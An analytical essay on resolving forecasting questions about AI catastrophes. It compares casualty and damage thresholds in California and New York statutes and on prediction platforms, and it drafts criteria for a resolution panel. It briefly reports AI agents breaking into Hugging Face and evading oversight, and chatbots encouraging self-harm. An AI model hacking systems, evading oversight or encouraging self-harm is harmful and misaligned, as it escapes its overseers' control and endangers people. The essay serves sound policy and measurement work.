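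As of early December 2026, no public body appears to be responsible for declaring that an AI catastrophe has occurred. Cal OES and the EU's AI Office receive incident reports, as New York's new office will from 2027, but none has to announce that an event has passed a catastrophe threshold. The Frontier Model Division, which California's Legislature cut from SB 1047, would have come closer to that role by providing guidance on emergencies.

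Existing bodies could still officially recognize some of the consequences. If someone used an AI model to design a virus, WHO could declare a health emergency, and if AI agents crippled the banking system, NBER might eventually date a recession from it. But WHO would judge the spread of the disease and NBER the fall in economic activity, and neither would have to determine whether AI was responsible. A question about an AI catastrophe would therefore need another source to establish that.

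## Casualty and dollar thresholds in existing forecasting questions

No official body is responsible for declaring an AI catastrophe, so question writers usually set their own death or dollar thresholds. Some of these match the thresholds in the state laws, though that doesn't show that anyone copied a law. Questions with the same thresholds can still be about quite different events.

### Where the laws' figures came from

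| Text | Deaths and serious injuries | Money | Do separate harms add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Yes, for a series of cyberattacks |
| RAISE Act, first version, passed June 2025 | 100 or more people | At least $1 billion | Not ruled out |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion | Yes, within one "scheme, or course of conduct" |
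| SB 53, signed September 2025 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act, second version, signed March 2026 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | No |

Legislative committees explained little about these numbers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) summarizes the $500 million thresholds in an early version of the bill without giving a reason for the amount. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten concedes that a $500 million cyberattack "isn't that bad in the grand scheme of things", but points out that someone could ask an AI capable of one such attack to carry out a second. This is a good reason for a law to set a fairly low threshold, but it matters less to a forecaster who wants to know how much harm will occur.

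In *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on the July draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection comments that the high threshold would capture only "the most dire situations". That explains why the threshold is high, but not why it was 100 rather than 50 or 500.

The later drop to 50 is harder to explain. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed about a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Lowering the casualty threshold broadens the bill, and the list doesn't mention it. Legislators may have offered the lower number to the bill's supporters in return for the other changes, but that is a guess.

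Those other changes matter more than the final law's lower casualty threshold. The July draft could have counted the $1.2 billion of AI-run frauds discussed earlier, because they were part of one scheme. It also covered models that only assisted in a cyberattack, so it could have included the gang's attack on the hospital network if enough patients had died. The final law would probably cover neither.

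### Questions with similar figures

The thresholds in Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* are close to those in the first RAISE Act. The question requires a single incident that results directly from an advanced AI's decisions, actions or output and causes $1 billion of damage, counting each death as $10 million. In October 2025, traders gave such an incident a 25% chance by the end of 2026, down from 34% in July, and a 71% chance by the end of 2030, the same as in July.

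The Manifold question converts deaths to dollars and adds them to the damage, while the state laws count the two separately. An incident that killed 45 people and caused $700 million of damage would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds but count on Manifold, because its total is $1.15 billion. An incident that killed 60 people and caused $100 million of damage would pass SB 53's casualty threshold but total only $700 million on Manifold, which is too little to count.

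Traders who commented on the question argued about AI's role, not about the figures. One suggested that the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, might already qualify if a chatbot had written the bug. The question's creator was reluctant to blame an AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted. The creator thought a terrorist's bomb should count if ChatGPT had invented a much more powerful design, but not if it had only given help available in a manual. The creator planned to annul a year with only borderline incidents, but promised to try for a definite Yes or No after a trader objected that annulment would cancel people's profits.

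Metaculus has two questions about AI malfunctions before 2032. In October 2025, its forecasters gave an 80% chance to a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a 40% chance to one that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. A year earlier, the chance of the larger event was 25%, according to the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024).

Forecasting questions used the figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion before the laws did. *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a draft question with the same figures and almost the same wording as the one on Metaculus. Both questions measure damage in 2021 dollars, so the figures can't have come from the RAISE Act. There is also no sign that New York's legislators took theirs from forecasters. Both groups may simply have chosen round numbers.

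Surveys of experts use other combinations of casualty and dollar thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 70%, and the public 35%. SB 53 has a similar casualty threshold but also counts serious injuries, and its dollar threshold is $1 billion.

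Examples of catastrophe in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* include more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, and intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

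Dividing each dollar threshold by the matching number of people shows how much damage each definition treats as equivalent to one death.

| Definition | People | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| First RAISE Act | 100, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Manifold, and the smaller event on Metaculus | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
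| Larger event on Metaculus | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The values range from $100,000 per death in the MIT definition to $2 billion per death in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, a 20,000-fold difference. If the Institute's question resolves Yes, deaths will probably be the reason, since 50 deaths are much more likely than $100 billion of damage. Under the MIT definition, $100 billion of damage is much easier to reach than 1 million deaths, so a reader who sees "1 million deaths" beside "21.5%" could easily think the experts are far more worried about mass death than they are.

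### Questions that name a law

Few public forecasting questions quote a statute's definition of harm. Those that name one of these laws are mostly about what will happen to the law. Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models* copied the bill's definition of a covered model, and the question's creator annulled it after the veto, as the rules required. Another Manifold question, which stood at 50% in April 2026, is about whether Congress will preempt SB 53. At least one question appears to be an exception. It is listed as a related question beside Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* and names both SB 1047 and $500 million of AI damage.

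Questions about the EU AI Act also tend to concern official action. Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) was about whether the Commission would designate a model as having systemic risk by the end of that year, and forecasters put the probability at 35%.

Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* lists the formal steps that count in 2026, including a formal request for information to a provider of one of the most capable models. The Commission has publicly confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the question should resolve Yes, whether or not those requests amount to an "investigation".

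A question can also use a legal standard of proof without using a legal definition. One Manifold question about AI agents damaging their own companies requires "preponderance of the evidence", the more-likely-than-not test that US civil juries use.

### How much a threshold changes the forecast

In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance to an incident causing more than $100 million of damage that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The hack fits the question's definition of loss of control, which includes an AI that evades human oversight, but the reported losses were far below $100 million. Without the dollar threshold, the question could have resolved Yes that month.

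To see the effect of a casualty threshold, suppose that the sizes of AI disasters follow a power law. The expected number of disasters that kill at least *x* people is then

N(*x*) = *C* × *x*^(−*a*),

where *C* depends on how common disasters are overall, and *a* on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 multiplies the expected number by 2^*a*. That is 1.4 if *a* is 0.5, and 2.8 if *a* is 1.5.

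Suppose also that forecasters expect 0.1 disasters with at least 100 deaths over five years, and that disasters happen independently. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. The table compares this chance with those for two lower thresholds. The last row uses an assumed ratio of two serious injuries for every death, so 17 deaths would mean 51 people killed or seriously injured.

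| What the question requires | Chance if *a* = 0.5 | Chance if *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 deaths | 10% | 10% |
| At least 50 deaths | 13% | 25% |
| More than 50 deaths and serious injuries | 22% | 76% |

Counting serious injuries changes the forecast more than halving the number of deaths required does. The ratio of injuries to deaths varies widely. The Boston Marathon bombs injured more than 80 people for each person they killed, so a similar attack could pass SB 53's threshold if enough of the injuries were serious.

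Nobody knows the right value of *a* for AI, and deaths from AI may not follow a power law at all. In a discussion on Manifold about AI killing a very large number of people, one commenter thought that in most such cases AI would kill everyone. Another asked why the toll would jump from nobody to everybody. If the toll does jump that way, lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 would hardly change the forecast.

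Dollar thresholds vary more between questions than casualty thresholds near 50 or 100 do. If damage also follows a power law, raising the threshold from $1 billion to $100 billion divides the expected number of disasters by 10 if *a* is 0.5, and by 1,000 if *a* is 1.5. The difference in dollar thresholds may explain much of the gap between two forecasts for roughly the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event would happen by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies about 16% overall. Metaculus' forecasters gave an 80% chance that an event with a higher casualty threshold but a much lower dollar threshold would happen before 2032. The questions were also worded differently, so we can't be certain that the thresholds explain the gap.

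Joining two conditions with "or" can only raise the chance of a Yes. If there is a 5% chance that an incident passes the casualty threshold, a 12% chance that one passes the dollar threshold, and a 3% chance of both, the chance of at least one is 14% (5% + 12% − 3%). A forecaster who thinks mainly about deaths will give a probability that is much too low.

Whether a question's dollar condition is met also depends on which losses count. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of Manifold and Metaculus questions, asked about the roughly $1 trillion fall in technology shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI went viral. The author replied that the rules of two of the questions did not explicitly exclude it. Manifold's $1 billion question, like SB 53, generally excludes stock market losses.

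### Anchoring and convention

A number can influence people's estimates even when they know it is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of volunteers, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

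Later evidence supports anchoring for factual estimates. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested the effect on more than 6,000 people and found that it was large for estimates such as the population of Chicago. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of judgment. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very little anchoring in how people valued ordinary goods.

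The casualty threshold in one question could anchor forecasters' answers to later ones. Forecasters who are first asked about an incident with more than 50 casualties might give a lower estimate of deaths from the decade's worst AI incident than those first asked about one with more than 5,000. A platform could test this by randomly showing forecasters one threshold or the other and comparing their estimates.

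A question writer may choose $1 billion because it is easy to remember or because other questions use it, without believing that a disaster of that size is especially likely. Finding the same figure in a law and a forecasting question is therefore not evidence of anchoring. This convention need not distort anyone's forecast, but it becomes a problem if readers assume that legislators or scientists found something special about $1 billion. The committees' explanations give little reason to think they did.

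### One threshold or several

Forecasts are easier to compare when their questions use the same casualty and dollar thresholds, but only if the rest of the wording also matches. In October 2025, Manifold's forecast was a 71% chance of an AI incident with 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage by the end of 2030, and Metaculus' was an 80% chance before 2032. But *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that Metaculus requires an AI to behave unexpectedly and excludes disasters that humans ordered or negligently allowed. Manifold includes an attack that a human orders, if the AI plans it. Forecasters on the two sites may therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is, even though their probabilities are similar.

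A single threshold also discards information, because a question that requires 100 deaths resolves the same way after 99 deaths as after none. The simplest remedy is to ask about several thresholds and keep the rest of the wording identical. Question writers could ask separately about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, and about several amounts of damage. They could also include SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, for comparison with the law.

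*The curve of AI death* argues for a series of questions that together trace a curve, as bond yields do for loans of different lengths. A proposed Metaculus question, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, has five thresholds from 100 to 1 million deaths, but moderators had not yet approved it.

Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* divides the harm AI could cause within a three-day period into bands, and treats every thousand deaths as equivalent to $1 billion in damage. Adding up the bands' probabilities gives the chance of reaching each level by the question's 2027 deadline.

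| Harm within three days | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least 100 deaths or $100 million | 35% |
| At least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion | 15% |
| At least 10,000 deaths or $10 billion | 10% |
| At least 100,000 deaths or $100 billion | 5% |

These chances fall slowly, with *a* between about 0.2 and 0.4, so traders seemed to think that a disaster, if one happened, had a good chance of being enormous. A single question at 100 deaths could not have shown this. But only a handful of people had traded, and they may have given similar chances to the upper bands because they had no way to tell them apart.

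Thin trading can also produce inconsistent probabilities. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found a Manifold series in which the chance of at least 10,000 deaths was 56% and the chance of at least 1,000 was 55%. The first can't exceed the second, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Asking about several thresholds makes such errors visible, and a platform can prevent them by requiring the chances to fall as the threshold rises.

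Very high and very low thresholds are less useful. A commenter on a Manifold question about a billion deaths pointed out that few people expect the site to exist after such an event, so traders have little reason to bet on Yes. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* counts any death, serious injury or loss above $100,000 as a serious incident. A threshold that low is met often enough to test forecasters' skill, but skill at predicting car crashes may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

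Adding thresholds doesn't settle who or what caused the harm. The creator of Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* would be less inclined to call an event an AI disaster if human workers or managers had made an obvious blunder. If a platform applied that approach to a series of questions with different thresholds, one disputed judgment about blame could change the answer to every question whose threshold the death toll had passed.

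## Writing a resolvable question from a statutory definition

A question that copies only a law's casualty threshold leaves open who decides whether AI was responsible. Copying the rest of the definition adds clauses that suit regulators better than forecasters. A question writer can fix some of these by editing the text, but others require human judgment.

### Where the definitions fit badly

The laws' definitions fit forecasting questions badly in five ways.

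| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| The definition describes a risk or a duty, not an event | A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 could exist for a decade without an injury |
| It reaches only certain developers or systems | SB 53's reporting definition leaves out 60 people injured by a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations |
| It leaves causation to a later judge | SB 1047 never defined "materially enabled" |
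| It has exclusions unrelated to severity | Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves out 12 deaths from diagnostic software because medical-device rules cover them |
| Nobody has to announce that an event met it | California's view of the Hugging Face hack came from an official's remark at a hearing |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that the state laws apply to only a handful of developers and that the EU's definition omits many harms most people would call serious.

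A question writer can fix three of these problems by requiring actual harm rather than a risk of harm, deleting the computing threshold, and choosing which exclusions to keep. Rewording the definition can't establish what caused a disaster or make an agency announce it, so someone still has to examine the evidence and decide.

### What is worth keeping

Some of the careful drafting in the statutes is worth using in forecasting questions. For example, SB 53 excludes information that the public can find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model, a qualification few question writers would have thought of.

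The statutes also state many of their exclusions explicitly. For example, under SB 53, a fall in share prices does not count as damage. The rules of some existing forecasting questions did not specify whether it counted.

A shared definition also makes forecasts easier to compare with other evidence. Three states use the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so forecasters, companies and regulators can at least base their arguments on the same wording.

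### One question in three versions

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will contribute to a disaster from 2027 through 2029 could take the definition from SB 53 in any of these versions of the question.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Official statement | Will Cal OES, California's Attorney General or a court state by the end of 2030 that a catastrophic risk, as defined in SB 53, materialized and caused harm from 2027 through 2029? |
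| Panel | Will a named panel find that an incident from 2027 through 2029 met a fixed version of SB 53's definition? |
| Published summary | Will any annual summary that Cal OES files from January 2028 through March 2030 report at least one critical safety incident? |

The official-statement version depends on an official using SB 53's formal terms. After a real disaster, the Attorney General could sue the developer under a different law and never use those terms.

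The published-summary version is easy to resolve, but a broken wrist could be enough for a Yes, and the summary might omit a disaster caused by a smaller model.

Both versions also need a sentence that prevents the platform from using a different source. Metaculus suggests stating that the question is about what the named source publishes, regardless of what other sources publish.

### Full criteria for the panel version

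A suitable title would be "Will AI contribute to a disaster of a kind listed in California's SB 53, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of property damage, from 2027 through 2029?" The criteria could read as follows.

1. The question resolves Yes if a single incident from 1 January 2027 through 31 December 2029 (UTC) kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property. An AI model must materially contribute to that harm by doing at least one of the following:
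   - giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
   - acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
   - evading the control of its developer or user
2. These conditions adapt the definition of "catastrophic risk" that SB 53 applies to companies' incident reports, as signed on 29 September 2025. They stay the same if California amends or repeals the law or Congress preempts it. Later official interpretations may inform the panel but do not bind it.
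3. Any AI model counts, whoever developed it and however much computing power its training took. Harm counts anywhere in the world, and nobody need have foreseen it.
4. A serious injury is one that requires at least one night in a hospital. Property includes money and digital assets, but not lost revenue or share value. When the panel considers whether conduct would be a crime, it assumes the intent that the crime requires.
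5. Harms belong to a single incident if they result from one attack or fault and the AI's conduct takes place within 30 days. Resulting deaths, injuries and damage count until 31 December 2029.
6. A model materially contributes if more than 50 of the deaths and serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of the damage, would not have occurred without it. Help does not count if the public could find substantially similar information from a source other than an AI model. Harm done by a government's armed forces does not count.
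7. The panel answers Yes if public evidence makes it more likely than not that one incident met all these conditions together.
8. The panel relies on sources in this order: findings by courts and accident investigators, other official figures and statements, independent researchers who have examined the relevant records, the developer's own statements, and news reports based on documents or named witnesses. A higher source prevails unless a lower one has newer evidence. An allegation in a lawsuit proves nothing by itself, and an agency's silence is not evidence that nothing happened.
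9. The panel gives a provisional answer by 1 March 2030. It gives a final answer by 1 March 2031, using evidence published by 31 December 2030.
10. Three named people decide by majority, and two named reserves replace anyone who leaves. None of them may forecast on the question, work for or invest in an AI developer, or have access to confidential incident reports. Each writes down an answer with reasons before discussing the case, and the platform publishes the reasons.
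11. If an incident clearly passes a harm threshold but secrecy or missing records prevent the panel from judging AI's role, the platform annuls the question. Otherwise, insufficient evidence means No.

The table applies these criteria to some of the earlier hypothetical cases.

| Case | Critical safety incident under SB 53's reporting definition? | Panel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent running on a smaller model releases chlorine and seriously injures 60 people | No | Yes |
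| A model controlling insulin pumps miscalculates doses and kills 300 patients | Unclear | Yes |
| Unsupervised agents steal $1.2 billion through 40,000 frauds over eight months | Probably No | No |
| A poisoner uses a stolen frontier model to kill one person | Yes | No |
| A gang uses a chatbot to attack a hospital network, and 30 patients die | No | No |

The frauds don't qualify under the 30-day rule because, at a steady rate, the agents would steal only about $150 million in any 30-day period. The rule applies only to the AI's conduct, so if an engineered virus were released within one week, deaths that occurred months later would still count.

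The contribution rule is stricter than SB 53's wording. If a nerve agent killed 70 people with a model's help and would have killed 40 without it, the model accounts for 30 deaths, which is too few for the incident to count. If the help raised the toll from 60 to 6,000, the incident counts. The panel still has to estimate how many people would have died without the model's help, but it at least knows that this is the number to estimate.

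The standard of proof applies to all the conditions together because each condition can be probable even when the combination is improbable. If the panel is 70% sure of each of three independent conditions (the casualty total, the model's conduct and its contribution), it is only about 34% sure that all three are met.

A question that covers all AI models still excludes cyberattacks directed by people, such as the gang's. A writer who wants to include such attacks should add them to the list of conduct and remove SB 53 from the title. The question would then be closer to what most people mean by an AI catastrophe, but harder to compare with reports made under the law.

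The extra year for evidence is a compromise. After the Tempe crash, it would have been long enough for the NTSB's preliminary report but not for its finding of probable cause. The provisional answer lets forecasters see a score sooner. Metaculus similarly lets an election question resolve on the initial call and change if the final result differs.

### Checking the criteria against an escalation framework

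*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on SB 53, the EU AI Act and rules from other industries. An assessor works through the criteria in order and ends with "escalate", "alert" or no action. The criteria are a useful checklist for question writers because they separate issues that the statutes combine.

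| The framework's criterion | Matching part of the panel's criteria |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Material contribution and standard of proof |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Coverage of all models, except in harm by armed forces |
| 3. Has a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, have its weights been stolen, or has its developer lost control? | The list of conduct covers weapons and loss of control, but the panel also requires harm |
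| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | The 30-day rule |
| 5. Has harm of a recognized kind occurred, and is it severe enough? | Casualty and property thresholds |
| 6. Does its spread require international coordination? | None |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | None |
| 8. Was there a near miss that could recur elsewhere? | None |

The differences come from the framework's purpose, which is to warn of harm before it occurs, even if some warnings prove unnecessary. Gomez and colleagues criticize both laws for often waiting until harm is confirmed, because a developer that notices a theft of model weights may never see what the thief does with them. A forecasting question about whether a disaster occurred can be resolved after the harm is confirmed.

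The framework grades confidence in AI's role as high, medium or low. A low-confidence incident stays under assessment while investigators look for better evidence. A panel could include the same grades in its provisional answer to warn forecasters that a No in March 2030 might change.

Severity is harder to define using the framework, which has a five-level scale and escalates anything "severe" or "catastrophic" but describes those levels mostly in words. Gomez and colleagues report that a language model's severity ratings in an existing database differed from human ratings 20% of the time. SB 53's numerical thresholds are better for resolving a question.

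The framework combines the harm from related incidents when it assesses patterns. Incidents with a shared technical cause count as related if they occur within about 30 days of each other, or within about 90 days if different models show the same behavior. Because the window rolls forward with each incident, eight months of daily frauds could form one cluster. The panel's fixed 30-day limit prevents this, which keeps the question closer to SB 53's "single incident".

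The researchers tested the framework on ten real incidents, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. One of the five was psychological harm from chatbots, escalated partly because OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed risk factors such as mania or suicidal thoughts. The panel question would not count this harm, however serious it is, because there was no single event on a particular date.

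The test also shows that a rule about scope can easily cause confusion. The framework excludes no field of use, yet the researchers discarded reports about Israel's targeting systems because the systems were military. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently.

A question writer can also copy the wrong definition. The paper cites the Labor Code for the incidents that companies must report under SB 53, but the Labor Code contains the broader definition for whistleblowers. A question that used it could wrongly count thefts of model weights that damage property but injure nobody.

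Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest choosing measurable proxies for legal categories before incidents occur. The panel, for example, used a night in a hospital as a proxy for "serious injury". For the EU's category of fundamental rights breaches, a question could resolve "yes" only if a regulator finds that one system unlawfully rejected at least 1,000 people.

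### How often do resolvers agree?

Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that might be among the top 1% in impact. Under its guidelines, writers of ordinary questions should leave resolution to the platform's staff, not to themselves or other users. A writer would therefore need the platform's agreement before naming a panel.

Little evidence exists on how consistently panels would judge AI disasters, but studies of similar tasks give some idea. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents resolve 1,499 questions, mostly about politics, regulation and economics. The agents were not unanimous on 131 of them, or about 9%. Two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on 100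 to 102. Resolvers therefore disagree on some questions even when they follow the same text, and different instructions add to the disagreement.

A human expert who checked 100 of the questions found four errors and took an average of 13 minutes per question. The expert would have annulled three, all because the necessary data were unavailable. Bosse and colleagues also found that the agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. That is a good reason to list sources in order of priority, whether people or AI systems do the research.

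Judging severity and causes is harder than looking up a published figure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children and compared coders' answers on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm, but only moderate on how the system had failed and on whether to flag an incident as a worst case.

Practice and clearer rules may help people classify incidents consistently. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two people separately labeled about a fifth of 156 service failures, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. When the researchers later had 31 incidents labeled again, about 90% of the new labels matched the earlier ones. But these were engineers sorting technical faults into four categories, which is much easier than deciding whether a chatbot contributed to a massacre.

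A panel could still copy the method by judging 20 invented incidents before its question opens, revising any rule that caused disagreement, and publishing its answers. These would show forecasters how the panel applies its rules.

Panels can also decide whether harm passed a threshold more easily than they can count cases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search a public database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, it found 12 matching entries, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The researchers recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A panel that knew only that an attack had killed between 200 and 40,000 people would have too wide a range for an estimate under that rule, but it could still say that the attack had passed the threshold of 50 deaths.

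### The objection that panels are subjective

Critics can object that a panel makes forecasters predict three people's opinions instead of events. How readily members blame AI may depend on whether they worry about it or admire the industry. The platform chooses the members, and a forecaster who thinks they made a mistake may have nobody to appeal to. These concerns are reasonable, especially when traders have money at stake.

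However, the other versions also depend on someone's judgment. A company employee decides whether to report an incident, and an official at Cal OES decides how to describe it in the summary. Neither has to explain the decision to forecasters, and the employee has a financial interest in it. The panel works from a fixed text and publishes its reasons, and its members cannot forecast on the question or work for an AI developer.

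*Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes two ways to write rules. A writer can put the details in at the start, or state principles and a procedure for settling details later. The panel's criteria combine both. They fix the thresholds, dates and exclusions in advance, because a writer can foresee disputes about them, but leave the panel to decide AI's role in a particular disaster, since that depends on facts no writer can foresee.

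Uncertainty about how the panel would rule on borderline cases should also have little effect on forecasts when the thresholds are high. Suppose there is a 6% chance of a disaster that any panel would accept, and a further 2% chance that the worst incident is a borderline one. If the panel would accept half of such borderline cases, the right forecast is 7%. A forecaster who wrongly assumed the panel would accept none of them, or all of them, would answer 6% or 8%. With a threshold of one death, borderline cases would be much more common, and uncertainty about the panel would be a much stronger objection.

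A three-member panel is also more consistent than a single judge. If each member has an independent 80% chance of answering correctly, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Two such panels would agree in about 81% of cases, compared with 68% for two single judges. The actual improvement would be smaller, because members who read the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake.

### Choosing a version

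| | Official statement | Panel | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between resolvers | High if the statement uses the formal term | High for clear disasters, lower near the thresholds | Very high if the summary gives a number |
| Speed | Possibly years, and perhaps never | Two months after the deadline for a provisional answer, 14 for a final one | Three months after the end of 2029, if Cal OES files on time |
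| Closeness to the event | Poor, because officials may say nothing | Good, apart from attacks directed by people | Poor, because it includes minor injuries and leaves out smaller models |

Suppose a qualifying disaster has a 10% chance of happening. If officials would confirm only 20% of such disasters in time and never raise a false alarm, the right forecast for the official-statement version is 2%. If the panel would recognize 80% of them and had a 1% chance of a false Yes when none occurred, the right forecast for the panel version is about 9%. These percentages are invented, but the panel version would be more informative even if the panel made considerably more mistakes.

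For most purposes, it is best to ask the panel and published-summary versions together, under titles that make the difference clear. Cal OES's summaries would give forecasters some feedback each year, while the panel would judge whether the disaster itself occurred. The panel need not take much time, since its members can answer No in an afternoon if no incident comes close to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.
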